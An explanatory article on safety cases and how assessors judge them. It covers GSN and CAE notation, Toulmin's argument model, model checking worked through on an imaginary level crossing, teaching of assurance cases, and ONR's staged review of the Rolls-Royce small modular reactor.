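# Safety cases built step by step for an assessor, and the formal tools that support their claims

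## What a safety case is and what an assessor does with it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, military aircraft and some medical devices write safety cases, and a regulator or another independent assessor judges them. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any critical property, such as security or reliability, so a safety case is one type of assurance case.

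Definitions of a safety case have shifted a little. Bishop and Bloomfield (1995), in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, called it "a documented body of evidence" that provides a convincing and valid argument. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, starts from the argument and treats the evidence as its support. The newer wording is the better guide to practice, because an assessor cannot tell from test reports alone why those tests were the right ones.

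A claim in a safety case is a statement about the system that can be true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide by the London safety consultancy Adelard, includes the example "Unit testing is complete". The guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* calls for a single unambiguous statement with a subject and a verb, so "the pump is adequately safe for routine use" can be a claim but "pump safety" cannot. Evidence is whatever the writer offers to support a claim, such as test results, analyses, proofs, records or expert judgements. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually through layers of smaller claims. The scope defines which system the case covers, where its boundary runs, who will use it and under what conditions. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. An assumption is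 something taken as true in the argument, and it needs support of its own.

### Why a list of tests is not enough

Developers of airliner software instead follow DO-178C, a guideline that sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, covering reviews, tests and documents. The guideline doesn't explain why meeting these objectives makes the software fit to fly. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, John Rushby (2015) tried to reconstruct the missing argument for one part of the guideline, the review of the software's high-level requirements. Two of the objectives fit easily into the argument. They say that the software requirements must contain everything the aircraft system needs and nothing it does not need. The purpose of the other five, such as the objective that requirements be verifiable, was harder to state. Rushby read some of them as reasons for extra confidence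 in the two main checks.

Checklists still have a good record. When Rushby wrote, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements given to the software's developers. Rushby's largest worry about safety cases was that a case written for one product gets far less scrutiny than a guideline gets from a committee. Checklists are less suited to new systems and methods because they distil experience of older systems. A developer who wants to use a different method has to justify the change without any written justification of the old methods to compare it with. In a safety case, the developer chooses the tests and analyses and has to defend the choice.

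### Where the practice came from

British nuclear operators began writing safety cases for their designs after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and legislation introduced in 1965 made this compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. After a large release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, the European Community required hazardous plants to produce a safety report. Offshore oil and gas stayed under older rules until an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988 and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade,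 though other changes the industry made after the disaster may have contributed.

The early cases were long prose narratives. In the late 1970s Britain considered an American reactor design whose shutdown system depended on computers, and the engineers found no good way to fit computer systems into a narrative. They began to require an explicit argument that the evidence met the goals. Even so, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in *Safety Case Development* (1995) that they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference industrial cases to find the argument, though there was often a convincing one.

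*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists rail, automotive, nuclear, air, medical, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that have adopted safety cases. Their legal force varies. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a safety case from makers of infusion pumps, which meter drugs into a patient's body, while DO-178C only mentions an assurance case as one way to justify departing from its usual methods.

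### Toulmin's model of argument

The engineers who gave safety arguments their present structure drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin complained that logicians divided arguments into only premises and conclusion, while any court of law draws finer distinctions. In his best-known example, someone claims that a man called Harry is a British subject, and a challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?" The answer, that Harry was born in Bermuda, is the data. The challenger may accept this and still ask, "How do you get there?" The speaker then needs a general rule that permits the step, rather than more facts about Harry. Toulmin called this rule the warrant, and here it is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject.

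Three further elements deal with doubt, and Verheij (2009) illustrates them with the same example in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. The rule holds only in general, so the claim that Harry is a British subject needs the qualifier *presumably*. If the challenger questions the rule, the speaker points to its backing, the nationality statutes. A rebuttal is a circumstance that would defeat the conclusion even if the data are true. For example, Harry's parents might have been aliens, or he might have become a naturalised American.

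Most of this carries over to engineering. Data become evidence, and the warrant becomes the reasoning in one step of the argument. A rebuttal corresponds to the failure of an assumption. The qualifier has largely dropped out of use, which Rushby regrets. He argues that unless every step of a case guarantees its conclusion, the writer should mark which steps do and which only suggest it.

### The same three nodes in two notations

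Two notations are in wide use for drawing such arguments. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). A small fragment is enough to show both. It adapts a case that Hawkins sketches for an insulin pump, with an invented item of evidence at the bottom:

- The infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
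- The risk of hypoglycaemia (blood sugar below the safe minimum) is as low as reasonably practicable.
- Report of tests on the pump's dose limit.

In GSN the first two nodes are goals, the notation's word for claims, and are drawn as rectangles. The third is a solution, a circle that refers to an item of evidence. An arrow with a solid head runs from each node down to the one that supports it. The writer can insert a strategy between the two goals, a parallelogram that describes the reasoning, here "argument over each hazard in the hazard log". Arrows with hollow heads attach background information. For example, a context node could point to the user's guide for the meaning of "routine use". An oval marked J gives a justification for a goal or strategy, and an oval marked A records an assumption, which SCSC defines as a statement the author intentionally leaves without support. A hollow diamond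 under a goal means that its argument is still unwritten. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal could then support itself.

Putting sub-goals under a goal means claiming that the sub-goals, if true, are enough to establish the goal. The fragment fails this test because the hazard log in Hawkins's example also contains hyperglycaemia, where blood sugar rises too high, and infection, and each needs its own claim under the top one.

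In CAE the same fragment consists of a claim, a subclaim and an item of evidence, and the arrows run upwards from support to claim. CAE has an argument node in place of GSN's optional strategy, and the writer uses it to explain why the supporting material is enough. Adelard's definition, as NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments* reproduces it, also makes this node optional but recommends it. CAE writers tend to write out the justification at length, while GSN writers rely more on the shape of the diagram to convey it. Rushby objects to leaving strategies out because two readers can then supply different reasons for the same arrow without noticing. In either notation, a neat diagram can still record a bad argument.

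### What the assessor asks

The developer or operator normally writes the case, in keeping with the Robens principle that whoever creates the risk must control it. The assessor is independent of the developer. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) lists certification bodies, auditors and regulators among the assessors, and customers, operators and members of the public as others likely to have an interest in the case.

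An assessor nearly always knows the system less well than the author does, which is why order matters in a review. SCSC recommends that reviewers first work out what the argument is, then check its form (circular reasoning, claims with nothing under them, evidence attached to no claim), then ask whether the author has explained each step well enough for anyone to judge it. If a case fails at one of these points there is little sense in going on, because an argument can look weak merely through poor explanation. Only then does the assessor attack the substance. Six questions apply to each claim and its support:

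| Quality | What the assessor asks | An argument that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support reach the whole claim? | A claim about all hazards, with evidence for some of them |
| Dependency | Are separate strands of support really independent? | Two analyses that start from the same flawed model |
| Definition | Are the conditions on the claim too narrow or too loose? | "The system is safe on Tuesdays" |
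| Directness | Does the evidence bear on the product itself? | Records of a good development process, offered alone |
| Relevance | Is the evidence about this claim and this system? | Tests of an earlier version of the software |
| Robustness | Would the claim survive a small change in the evidence? | A target that an optimistic analysis only just meets |

The assessor also looks for defeaters that the author left out. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or the step between them. Some defeaters rebut a claim directly, as when an old incident report shows that a failure the case says has never occurred did in fact occur. Others undercut the step from evidence to claim without disputing the evidence. For example, if a vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, we might conclude that the driver is breaking the speed limit, but learning that the road is private undercuts that conclusion.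 Rushby compares defeaters to hazards and suggests that reviewers search for them just as systematically, partly because people who want a system approved tend to notice the evidence in its favour.

The assessor then examines the evidence itself. If the case claims that the developer has closed out every hazard in the log, the assessor checks the log. The assessor also asks who did and who reviewed any hand-written analysis, and what grounds there are for trusting any tool whose output the case uses.

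What an assessor can do about an unsatisfactory case depends on their role. An auditor may only be able to report the problem, while a regulator can withhold the approval the system needs to operate. Some regulators can also shape the case before anyone writes it. In American civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration consults the manufacturer at the outset and decides which regulations apply. It can also add special conditions, as it did to protect the Boeing 787's data networks. Some regulators review a case in stages as the design matures. Few will formally accept an unfinished one, so SCSC advises developers to seek a "non-negative" response to early drafts, meaning that the assessor has seen no serious flaw so far.

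### Why the list of hazards stays open

A deductive argument guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, while an inductive one only makes it likely. Bishop and Bloomfield allow both within a single case, which might include a proof that two devices can never lock each other up while communicating, a failure rate calculated from component data, and a judgement that the developer followed good design rules. The case as a whole is inductive, and the insulin pump shows one source of the uncertainty. Even if the developer has completely controlled hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia and infection, alone and in combination, it follows deductively that the pump is safe only if we add the premise that there are no other hazards.

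That premise cannot be proved, because it covers everything that could go wrong with a real device, among real patients, over its whole life, and developers can report only the hazards they have found. They can offer evidence about how they searched, such as which method of hazard analysis they used, who took part, and what earlier accidents with similar pumps they studied. This evidence makes an oversight less likely but cannot rule out a hazard that nobody thought of. Rushby concedes this, although he wants the reasoning steps of a case to be deductive wherever possible, a proposal that belongs to a long dispute over putting safety arguments into logic. SCSC's introductory example openly treats "All credible hazards have been identified" as an assumption by placing it in an oval marked A. An assessor who sees that oval should ask what evidence supports the assumption.

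### Checking a model and checking the world

Some claims in a safety case can be proved, provided they are about a formal model, which is a mathematical description of a system's states and how they change. A toy model of the pump might record three yes-or-no facts: whether the motor is running, whether the reservoir is empty and whether the alarm is on. The model then has eight possible states, plus rules for moving between them. A property is a precise statement about the model's behaviour, such as that the motor never runs while the alarm is on.

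Model checking automatically searches the states the model can reach for a violation of the property. The program begins at the starting state, follows every change the rules allow, and stops when it finds a violation or has no new states left to visit. If it finds a violation, it prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led there. For example, the motor starts, the reservoir runs empty, the alarm sounds, and the motor keeps running because no rule stops it. Engineers value counterexamples because they can compare each one with the real design. If a complete search finds no violation, the property holds in every reachable state of the model. The search can become very large because each further yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and thirty such facts allow more than a billion.

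A proof assistant is a program that helps a person write a mathematical proof and checks every step. This lets it handle models with infinitely many states, but it takes far more human effort.

Either tool can check whether a claim holds in the model, but not whether the model fits the pump. Rushby illustrates the gap with a syllogism: all men are mortal, Spiderman is a man, so Spiderman is mortal. A program that checks the logic will accept this, and only a reader who knows about Spiderman will object to the second premise. Similarly, the alarm in the toy model comes on whenever the rules require it, but the model has no state for a broken loudspeaker, which a pump in a hospital may have.

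For this reason, Bishop and Bloomfield ask for an independent check of the formal argument and explicit validation of the model's assumptions when a case relies on a proof. They also show how the conclusion can account for an assumption that may not always hold. Suppose engineers prove that a plant is safe provided at least two feed pumps are always available. They then separately estimate how often that condition will fail, and the final claim becomes a probability, such as a 0.999 chance of safe operation in any year. If the assessor then discovers that all the pumps draw on a single power supply, the proof about the model is still valid, but the developer has to recalculate the probability.

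## A level crossing argued step by step, as in a class

NASA's course on assurance cases teaches people to judge a case before it teaches them to write one. *Understanding Assurance Cases* (Holloway, 2020) divides the course into five modules. The first, Foundation, covers the terms and notations. Application covers the history of the approach and its uses in different industries. In Evaluation, students learn which properties a case should and should not have, go through the steps of an assessment and suggest repairs. They then build a simple case of their own in Creation. The last module, Speculation, looks at current research and at how assurance cases might fit into a regulator's existing rules. Holloway first gave the course in 2015 and 2016, to staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and of NASA's Langley Research Center. The order suits the FAA staff, who are more likely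 to receive a case than to write one.

The course came out of a 2012 agreement between the two agencies, under which NASA also reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, the guideline for airliner software. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) starts with the shortest argument, for Level D, the least critical software for which the guideline sets objectives. It then works through what each higher level adds, up to Level A. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) takes a similar approach to teaching arguments that an aviation system has the properties it needs for approval. It narrates a series of small examples about an imaginary subsystem, each building on the last, and then returns to some of the same arguments from an assessor's point of view.

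Universities tend to teach the writing and reviewing of safety cases together. The University of York's *Safety Case Development & Review*, a master's-level module running in 2026–27 and marked entirely on coursework, requires students to present arguments in both prose and diagrams, evaluate arguments and evidence, and explain how to maintain a case over a system's life. The conference tutorial *System Safety Part 2* gives 45 minutes to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), mixed with exercises, and another 45 minutes to a case study in which groups of three to five people draft and present a safety argument.

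*An Education-oriented ISO 26262 Interpretation Combined with Constructive Alignment* describes how Gallina planned a module on safety standards at Mälardalen University in Sweden as if the students were safety-critical components. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, grades hazards by how strictly engineers must control them. Gallina graded skills the same way, asking what could go wrong at work if an engineer had not learned each one.

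### The six-step method

Most teaching of GSN relies on a method by Tim Kelly for building an argument from the top down. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) explains it with an imaginary factory press:

1. State the goal. The press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant.
2. Define the basis of the goal. Context nodes point to documents describing the press, its operation and the plant. "Acceptably safe" needs no definition here, because the argument underneath will show what it means.
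3. Choose a strategy. The author argues over every identified operating hazard and, separately, over compliance with every applicable standard and regulation.
4. Define the basis of the strategy. The hazard argument needs a list of the identified hazards. The author also records any assumptions, and gives reasons for the strategy if a reader might doubt it.
5. Elaborate the strategy into new goals. Each hazard gets its own goal, for example that the design sufficiently mitigates the danger of the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands. Each new goal goes back to step 1.
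6. Attach evidence when a goal is simple enough to need no further argument. One branch of the press example ends in an inspection report.

The inspection report supports a goal about a safety cage around the motor, clutch and belts. The diagram shows that the goal beside it, that the press will halt safely if someone tampers with the cage, has no evidence yet.

Sometimes the evidence at the bottom of a branch does not cover the claim. If the author cannot find better evidence, the author has to weaken the claim to match what there is, then go back up the branch and check every claim that depended on it. The standard also describes a bottom-up method for projects that have many test reports but no argument. It recommends this method only to people experienced with GSN, because it takes skill to see which claims a set of reports could jointly support.

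### Why one claim at a time

The same standard allows only one claim in each goal. Its example of a bad goal is the claim that a design copes with "common-cause and common-mode faults". If the evidence covers only one of these, an assessor can neither accept nor reject the goal. If the author splits the goal in two, the assessor can accept one and send the other back. The working group also warns against the "essay in the box", a single node that summarises the whole argument.

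Small claims help a learner by splitting a question that nobody can answer at once, such as whether a press is safe, into smaller ones whose answers a teacher can mark. They also let a reviewer state a disagreement precisely. One reason *Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research Software* (2024) gives for using GSN is that an argument that is easy to read is also easy to challenge. According to guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, a team can use strategies as placeholders while it is still working out the goals below them. Outside reviewers can then comment on the approach before the evidence exists, as regulators do when they review a reactor design in stages.

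The opposite fault, an argument that stays too abstract, seems to be common in practice. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) criticises arguments whose evidence nodes refer to large packages of analysis and whose strategies conceal several difficult steps. It proposes a template that follows the hazard analysis, so that each identified cause of a hazard leads to a design change, and each change leads to separate claims that the developer has specified, implemented and verified it.

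### What the measurements cover

There is little evidence on how well any of this teaching works. Holloway lists what students should be able to do after each module but reports no test of whether they could. Wasson and Holloway leave developing training and curricula to later work.

Gleirscher and Carlan tried their template in a class, where they trained 18 master's students in three methods of hazard analysis. Working in groups of three, the students analysed an anti-lock braking system, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a controller for train doors, and then wrote safety arguments. Four of the six groups applied the template directly to their earlier analysis. That is encouraging, but every group had seen the template, so we cannot tell from the exercise whether it improved the arguments.

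A proper comparison of groups working with and without a safety-case tool is hard to arrange. Johnson's 2004 assignment at the University of Glasgow, in *Safety-Critical Systems*, asked students to build and evaluate a tool for developing safety cases. He suggested giving the tool to one group and withholding it from another, but raised the problems of how to ensure that both groups began with the same expertise and how to grade the arguments they produced. The difficulty extends beyond teaching. *Safety Cases*, a review of the evidence for the method, lists among its open questions which research methods could show that safety cases meet the needs they are meant to address.

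The nearest measured result comes from a 12-week undergraduate philosophy seminar, which Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*. Students used software to diagram the arguments in philosophical texts and received individual feedback every week. Their scores on the logical-reasoning part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, rose substantially more than a comparison group's. The researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, and reading a philosopher's argument differs from judging an engineer's, but the skill is close to the one Holloway's Evaluation module is meant to teach.

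In *More Programming Than Programming*, Noble, Streader and colleagues (2022) describe rebuilding a course for about 100 students in New Zealand around Dafny, a programming language with a tool that tries to prove that each program meets its specification. Students could submit answers as often as they liked and immediately see how many checks had succeeded. More students stayed on the course, and they gave it its best evaluation in at least ten years, although they found the tool difficult. Noble and colleagues did not compare what students learned in the old and new courses. *Assurance Cases as a Didactic Tool for Information Security* reports that assurance cases were effective for teaching, but the subject was security and the cases were a framework for learning it.

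The best argument for teaching one claim at a time is still practical. Assessors have to accept or reject claims, which they can do only if they can tell them apart.

### A claim about a crossing

The rest of this section works through an illustration. The crossing is imaginary and much simpler than a real one, with one road, one railway track and one train. The claim is:

*No train is on the crossing while the barrier is up.*

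In a full safety case, this claim would support a top goal such as "the crossing is acceptably safe for road users and trains at this site". The strategy linking the two would be to address each identified hazard in turn. This claim addresses one of them, a train crossing the road while it is open to traffic.

An assessor would first ask what "on" and "up" mean in the claim. Suppose the developer gives these definitions. A train is *near* from the moment the track equipment detects it until it reaches the road, *on* while any part of it is on the road, and *away* at all other times. The barrier is *down* only when it is fully lowered, so a half-lowered barrier is still *up*. This last definition is cautious, because a car can drive under a barrier that has only begun to fall.

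The developer's strategy for the claim is to search every reachable state of a formal model, and the evidence will be the result of the search.

### The crossing without a signal

With three positions for the train and two for the barrier, the model has six possible states. It starts with the train away and the barrier up, and five moves can change it:

| Move | When it can happen | What it changes |
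|---|---|---|
| Approach | The train is away | The train is near |
| Lower | The train is near and the barrier is up | The barrier is down |
| Enter | The train is near | The train is on the crossing |
| Leave | The train is on the crossing | The train is away |
| Raise | The train is away and the barrier is down | The barrier is up |

The model checker begins at the starting state, where the only possible move is for the train to approach. With the train near and the barrier up, two moves are possible. Lowering the barrier leads to a safe state, but if the train enters, it is on the crossing with the barrier up, which violates the claim. The counterexample therefore has two moves, approach and enter.

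If the program continued, it would find that all six states are reachable. When the barrier comes down in time, the train enters and leaves the crossing while the barrier is down, and the barrier is still down when the train is away. The violation occurs in only one of the six states, and a tester who watched a hundred trains pass a well-timed barrier might never see it. *Formal Methods in Railways* (2021), a survey of the field, draws the same contrast between model checking and simulation.

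The assessor now asks whether the counterexample could happen at the real crossing. The developer may object that the barrier takes ten seconds to fall and the fastest train needs thirty to arrive. That could be a good answer, but the model does not represent time, so the search cannot support it. The developer would need a new claim about warning times, with evidence about train speeds, the position of the detector and what happens if cold weather slows the barrier motor. Alternatively, the developer could change the design so that the train has to wait.

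Here the developer can read the counterexample at a glance. Failures in real railway software need more explanation because they may involve many signals and sections of track. *Why does it fail?* (2026) treats finding the explanation as a separate problem and demonstrates its method on a small railway layout. In *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2021) report that SafeCap, a tool for checking railway control software, uses signalling engineers' notation to report errors. The people correcting the design can then follow the diagnosis without learning logic.

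### Adding a signal

The developer puts a signal in front of the crossing. It starts at red, and it can turn green only when the train is near and the barrier is down. The train can now enter only on green, and when it leaves, the signal returns to red. The other rules stay as they were.

The signal doubles the number of possible states to 12. Starting from the train away, the barrier up and the signal red, the program can reach only six of them:

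| State | Train | Barrier | Signal | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Away | Up | Red | Approach, to state 2 |
| 2 | Near | Up | Red | Lower, to state 3 |
| 3 | Near | Down | Red | Turn green, to state 4 |
| 4 | Near | Down | Green | Enter, to state 5 |
| 5 | On | Down | Green | Leave, to state 6 |
| 6 | Away | Down | Red | Raise, to state 1; or approach, to state 3 |

The train is on the crossing only in state 5, where the barrier is down. Every move in the last column leads to a state already in the table, so the search is complete and the claim holds in this model.

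An assessor may not want to rely on the program's result. With so few states, anyone can check the table by hand, but a shorter method, which also works for much larger models, is to use an invariant. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that no move can make false. If we can find one that implies the claim, we have a proof without listing any states.

The claim itself will not do as the invariant. Consider a state with the train near, the barrier up and the signal green. It satisfies the claim, since no train is on the crossing, but the very next move could put one there. The search never reaches this state, but to prove that, we need a stronger statement. This one has two parts:

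- A: If the signal is green, the barrier is down and the train is near or on the crossing.
- B: If the train is on the crossing, the signal is green.

At the start the signal is red and the train is away, so both parts hold. Now take the moves in turn:

- Approach: the train was away, so by A the signal was red, and it stays red.
- Lower: the barrier comes down while the train is near, which cannot break either part.
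- Turn green: this requires the barrier to be down and the train to be near, exactly as A demands.
- Enter: this requires a green signal, so B holds, and by A the barrier is already down.
- Leave: the signal turns red and the train is away, so neither part has anything to forbid.
- Raise: the train is away, so by A the signal is red, and lifting the barrier breaks nothing.

The claim follows because the signal is green whenever a train is on the crossing (B), and the barrier is down whenever the signal is green (A). In this small model, the invariant also happens to hold in all six states in the table and fail in the other six.

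The proof settles the question about the model, so the assessor next asks whether someone copied the model's rules by hand from the design, and whether anyone has compared them with the software that will run at the crossing. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes a way to avoid hand-copying for an interlocking, the control system that prevents conflicting train movements at a station. A program generates the model of the interlocking from the same data that configures the real one. Separate inputs describe how trains move through the station's track layout and which safety properties must hold. Generating the model this way removes one source of error, but the assessor must now ask why the program should be trusted.

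In 2021 engineers were using SafeCap, the checking tool, only to supplement manual reviews and tests. Iliasov and colleagues were writing a safety case for the tool so that it could replace some of that work.

The choice of variables introduces another assumption, because the model has only one train. The signal stays green until that train has left, so a second train following closely could pass it while the first was still on the crossing. The barrier might then rise behind the first train and in front of the second. To rely on the proof, a developer must either show that two trains can never be that close together or add a second train to the model.

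### A crossing that no train can use

Suppose a programmer makes a mistake and the signal can never turn green. The program now reaches only states 1, 2 and 3 in the table. The train approaches, the barrier comes down, and nothing more can happen. No train is ever on the crossing, so no train is ever on it while the barrier is up. The search finds no violation, just as it did for the working design.

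An assessor who saw only that report could not tell the two designs apart. The crossing also has to be useful, which is a separate claim: every train that comes near eventually crosses. This claim holds in the working design, provided that the system does not stop when a move is available. A near train is always in state 2, 3 or 4, each of these allows only one move, and those moves lead to the crossing. The claim fails in the faulty design, and the counterexample is a train that waits forever at a red signal.

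Road users also need a claim of usefulness, and the most obvious one is that the barrier always rises again eventually. The working design does not meet this claim. In state 6 the train has left and the barrier may rise, but the next train may approach first, so the model can cycle through states 3, 4, 5 and 6 forever with the barrier down. Whether this matters depends on the timetable, which the developer could offer as evidence that the gaps between trains are long enough. Long closures also affect safety, because people who wait too long may try to get around the barrier.

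Specifications that are true but too weak are a standard problem in teaching formal methods. When students on the New Zealand course write their own specifications, the teachers can use Dafny to compare them with hidden reference versions and check whether an important property is missing. A developer has no such reference version, so the assessor has to look for missing claims.

### A driver who passes a red signal

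We now return to the working design, in which the signal can turn green, and change one rule so that the train can enter whenever it is near, whatever the signal shows. The earlier counterexample is possible again. The train approaches and then enters, which puts it on the crossing with the barrier up and the signal red. Eight of the 12 states are now reachable, and only this one violates the claim.

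The problem is that the proof of part B of the invariant relied on drivers stopping at red. Part B held because entering required a green signal. This requirement appeared as a rule of the system alongside the rules for the barrier and the signal, but those describe equipment that the developer builds, while the rule for entering describes what a driver does.

The developer should record this as an assumption beside the strategy. Useful evidence might include records of how often drivers pass red signals on similar lines, how far away they can see this signal, and the braking distances of the line's trains. None of it will show that drivers always stop. The developer therefore has to weaken the claim to something like "no train is on the crossing while the barrier is up, provided that drivers obey the signal", and then check whether the argument still supports the top goal.

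To take invented figures, if 20,000 trains a year come to the signal at red and one driver in 100,000 fails to stop, a train will pass it at red about once every five years on average. The barrier would already be down on some of those occasions, so the dangerous event would be rarer, but the assessor still has to decide whether its rate is acceptable. The proof's only contribution to that decision is to show that, in the model, the violation cannot occur without a driver's error.

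The developer could instead fit equipment that brakes the train automatically if it passes a red signal. A claim about the brakes then replaces the assumption about drivers. This claim is easier to test but needs its own branch of the argument. Gleirscher and Carlan work through such a branch for their train doors. The hazard is a train departing with its doors open, and one possible cause is that the door position sensor and the additional infrared sensors are all faulty. If the developer fits more robust sensors, their template requires separate claims about the sensors' requirements, installation and verification. The automatic brake would need the same three kinds of claim.

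### The car between the barriers

One hazard has not come up in any of these searches. A car drives onto the crossing while the barriers are up and stalls, and the barriers close on both sides of it. The signal turns green, and the train enters and hits the car. The claim is still true, because the barriers are down when the train hits the car.

The program cannot report this because the model does not include a car. As with the insulin pump, the assessor has to ask how the developer looked for hazards, and in particular whether anyone who drives over this crossing took part in the search.

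Once someone has thought of the car, the model checker can help again. The developer can add a car to the model. It is either on the crossing or off it, and it can drive on only while the barrier is up. The new claim is that no train is on the crossing while a car is there. The model checker finds a counterexample of five moves: the car drives on, the train approaches, the barrier lowers, the signal turns green and the train enters. The original claim holds in every state of this sequence.

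One possible repair is to let the signal turn green only when the crossing is clear. This works in the enlarged model because no car can drive onto the crossing after the barrier has come down. At the real crossing, someone or something has to check that the road is clear. If a detector does this, the assessor will want to know how often it misses a car and whether it can detect a motorcycle or a person who has fallen.

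## Reactor designs reviewed in stages

The stalled car was easy to deal with because the crossing had not been built yet. If someone had thought of the car only after the crossing opened, adding a detector would have meant digging up the road and stopping trains during the work. Developers of large systems therefore often write the safety case in phases, so that an assessor can find flaws while they are still easy to fix.

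A common scheme has three phases. Before the detailed design, the developer writes a preliminary safety case, which sets out the known hazards, the main claims and the evidence the developer intends to collect. An interim safety case follows once the design has largely settled, and adds analyses and early test results. The operational safety case, which must be ready before the system enters service, describes the system as built, the results of final tests and the rules for running and maintaining it. The top claims may barely change between phases, but the developer should replace the planned evidence beneath them with actual evidence.

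### Who submits what

Britain has applied this idea to reactors since 2007 through Generic Design Assessment (GDA). The assessors judge a design for a typical site, before anyone has permission to build it at a real one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) covers safety and security, while the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales cover waste and pollution. The company behind the design asks the government for an assessment and pays ONR's costs. GDA is voluntary, so an operator may apply for a site licence with a design that has not been through it, but ONR expects most new designs to go through GDA.

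ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) divides the work into three steps:

| Step | What the company submits | What ONR does | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | An outline of the design, its hazards and main safety claims, the site conditions it assumes, and the gaps it has found against British expectations | Agrees the scope and timetable, and examines how the company writes and checks its safety case | 12 months |
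| 2. Fundamental assessment | A list of possible faults with the protection against each, supporting safety analyses, and descriptions of the main systems | Looks for any shortfall serious enough to rule out construction | 12 months |
| 3. Detailed assessment | The remaining evidence, then a consolidated case that includes all agreed changes | Examines samples of the evidence in depth, sometimes with its own calculations | 24 months |

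During Step 2, the company freezes its design at an agreed date, and the safety case must match the frozen version exactly. Otherwise, an assessor could spend months on a cooling system that the designers had already replaced. The company can freeze a newer version later, but it must control and record the changes in between. Before each new step, the company and ONR review whether they are ready, and ONR can refuse to go on.

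ONR's assessors review the highest-level claims broadly, then read only samples of the evidence from the areas that matter most for safety, with a few from areas that matter less. Their confidence in the rest of the evidence therefore depends on those samples and on the company's own procedures, which is a good reason to examine those procedures in Step 1.

### The Rolls-Royce reactor

Rolls-Royce SMR Limited is developing a small modular reactor (SMR), a 470-megawatt plant that workers would assemble on site from factory-built modules. It uses pressurised water, like most of the world's reactors. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024) notes that earlier companies entered GDA with designs that already existed or were under construction. The Rolls-Royce design was unfinished when it entered, so the designers have been working on it while the assessors review it.

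The company planned to complete the three steps in at most 57 months, according to *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR*. Step 1 began in April 2022 and took 12 months, and Step 2 took 16, ending in July 2024. The plan allowed 29 months for Step 3, to December 2026. The detailed step for the UK HPR1000, the last large reactor to complete the process, took two years, from February 2020 to February 2022, according to its *Step 4*.

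The safety case grew with each step. In Step 1 the regulators assessed just over 40 submissions, according to World Nuclear News' *UK assessment of Rolls-Royce SMR design progresses*. In Step 2 ONR sampled more than 900 and agreed a schedule of over 1,000 more for Step 3. The company began with a preliminary safety report, then wrote a case with 33 top-level chapters, which state the claims and summarise the arguments, and two lower tiers for the details. It submitted the first version of the chapters at the start of Step 2 and the second at the end, matched to the design as it stood in December 2023.

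By the end of Step 2, ONR had found no fundamental shortfall in safety or security. It had long experience of pressurised water reactors, and it approved of the design's reliance on natural processes in an emergency. If the pumps lose power, for example, water can circulate by itself and carry heat from the reactor to large tanks.

Most of ONR's other conclusions were about what the company would probably be able to show. ONR considered the claims credible but still wanted detailed evidence that the design could meet them. Based on preliminary calculations, it expected the plant to meet the radiation dose limits. It was satisfied with the company's method for reducing risks as far as reasonably practicable, but said that nobody could judge the result until the design was more mature. The company aims for reactor core damage less than once in ten million years of operation. To support that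 figure, it needs a full probabilistic safety analysis, which combines the likelihoods of many separate failures and was still under development.

### How assessors raise and close questions

ONR's questions have three grades. A regulatory query is a request for clarification and need not imply that anything is wrong. A regulatory observation records a possible shortfall that the company must do new work to resolve. A regulatory issue records a serious shortfall that could prevent acceptance of the design. ONR can raise a query to a higher grade if the answer is poor.

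For each observation or issue, the company writes a resolution plan listing the work it will do and the dates. ONR publishes the question and the plan, assesses the new work, and publishes a confirmation when it is satisfied. ONR also sets deadlines. Its *Cyber Security assessment submissions* (2025), an observation dated 2 September, gave the company three weeks to acknowledge it and seven to agree a plan. In all of Step 2, ONR issued 208 queries, two observations and no issues. One observation concerned the development of the safety case, and the other concerned the probabilistic analysis.

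A single observation about spent fuel led to a lot of work. When full, the plant's storage pool will hold several reactor cores' worth of spent fuel. The company had concentrated on faults that occur while the reactor is running, and had done less work on faults in the pool or in moving fuel around the plant. ONR asked it to define what the safety case for fuel handling would cover, and then to show that the design could withstand every fault on a systematic list.

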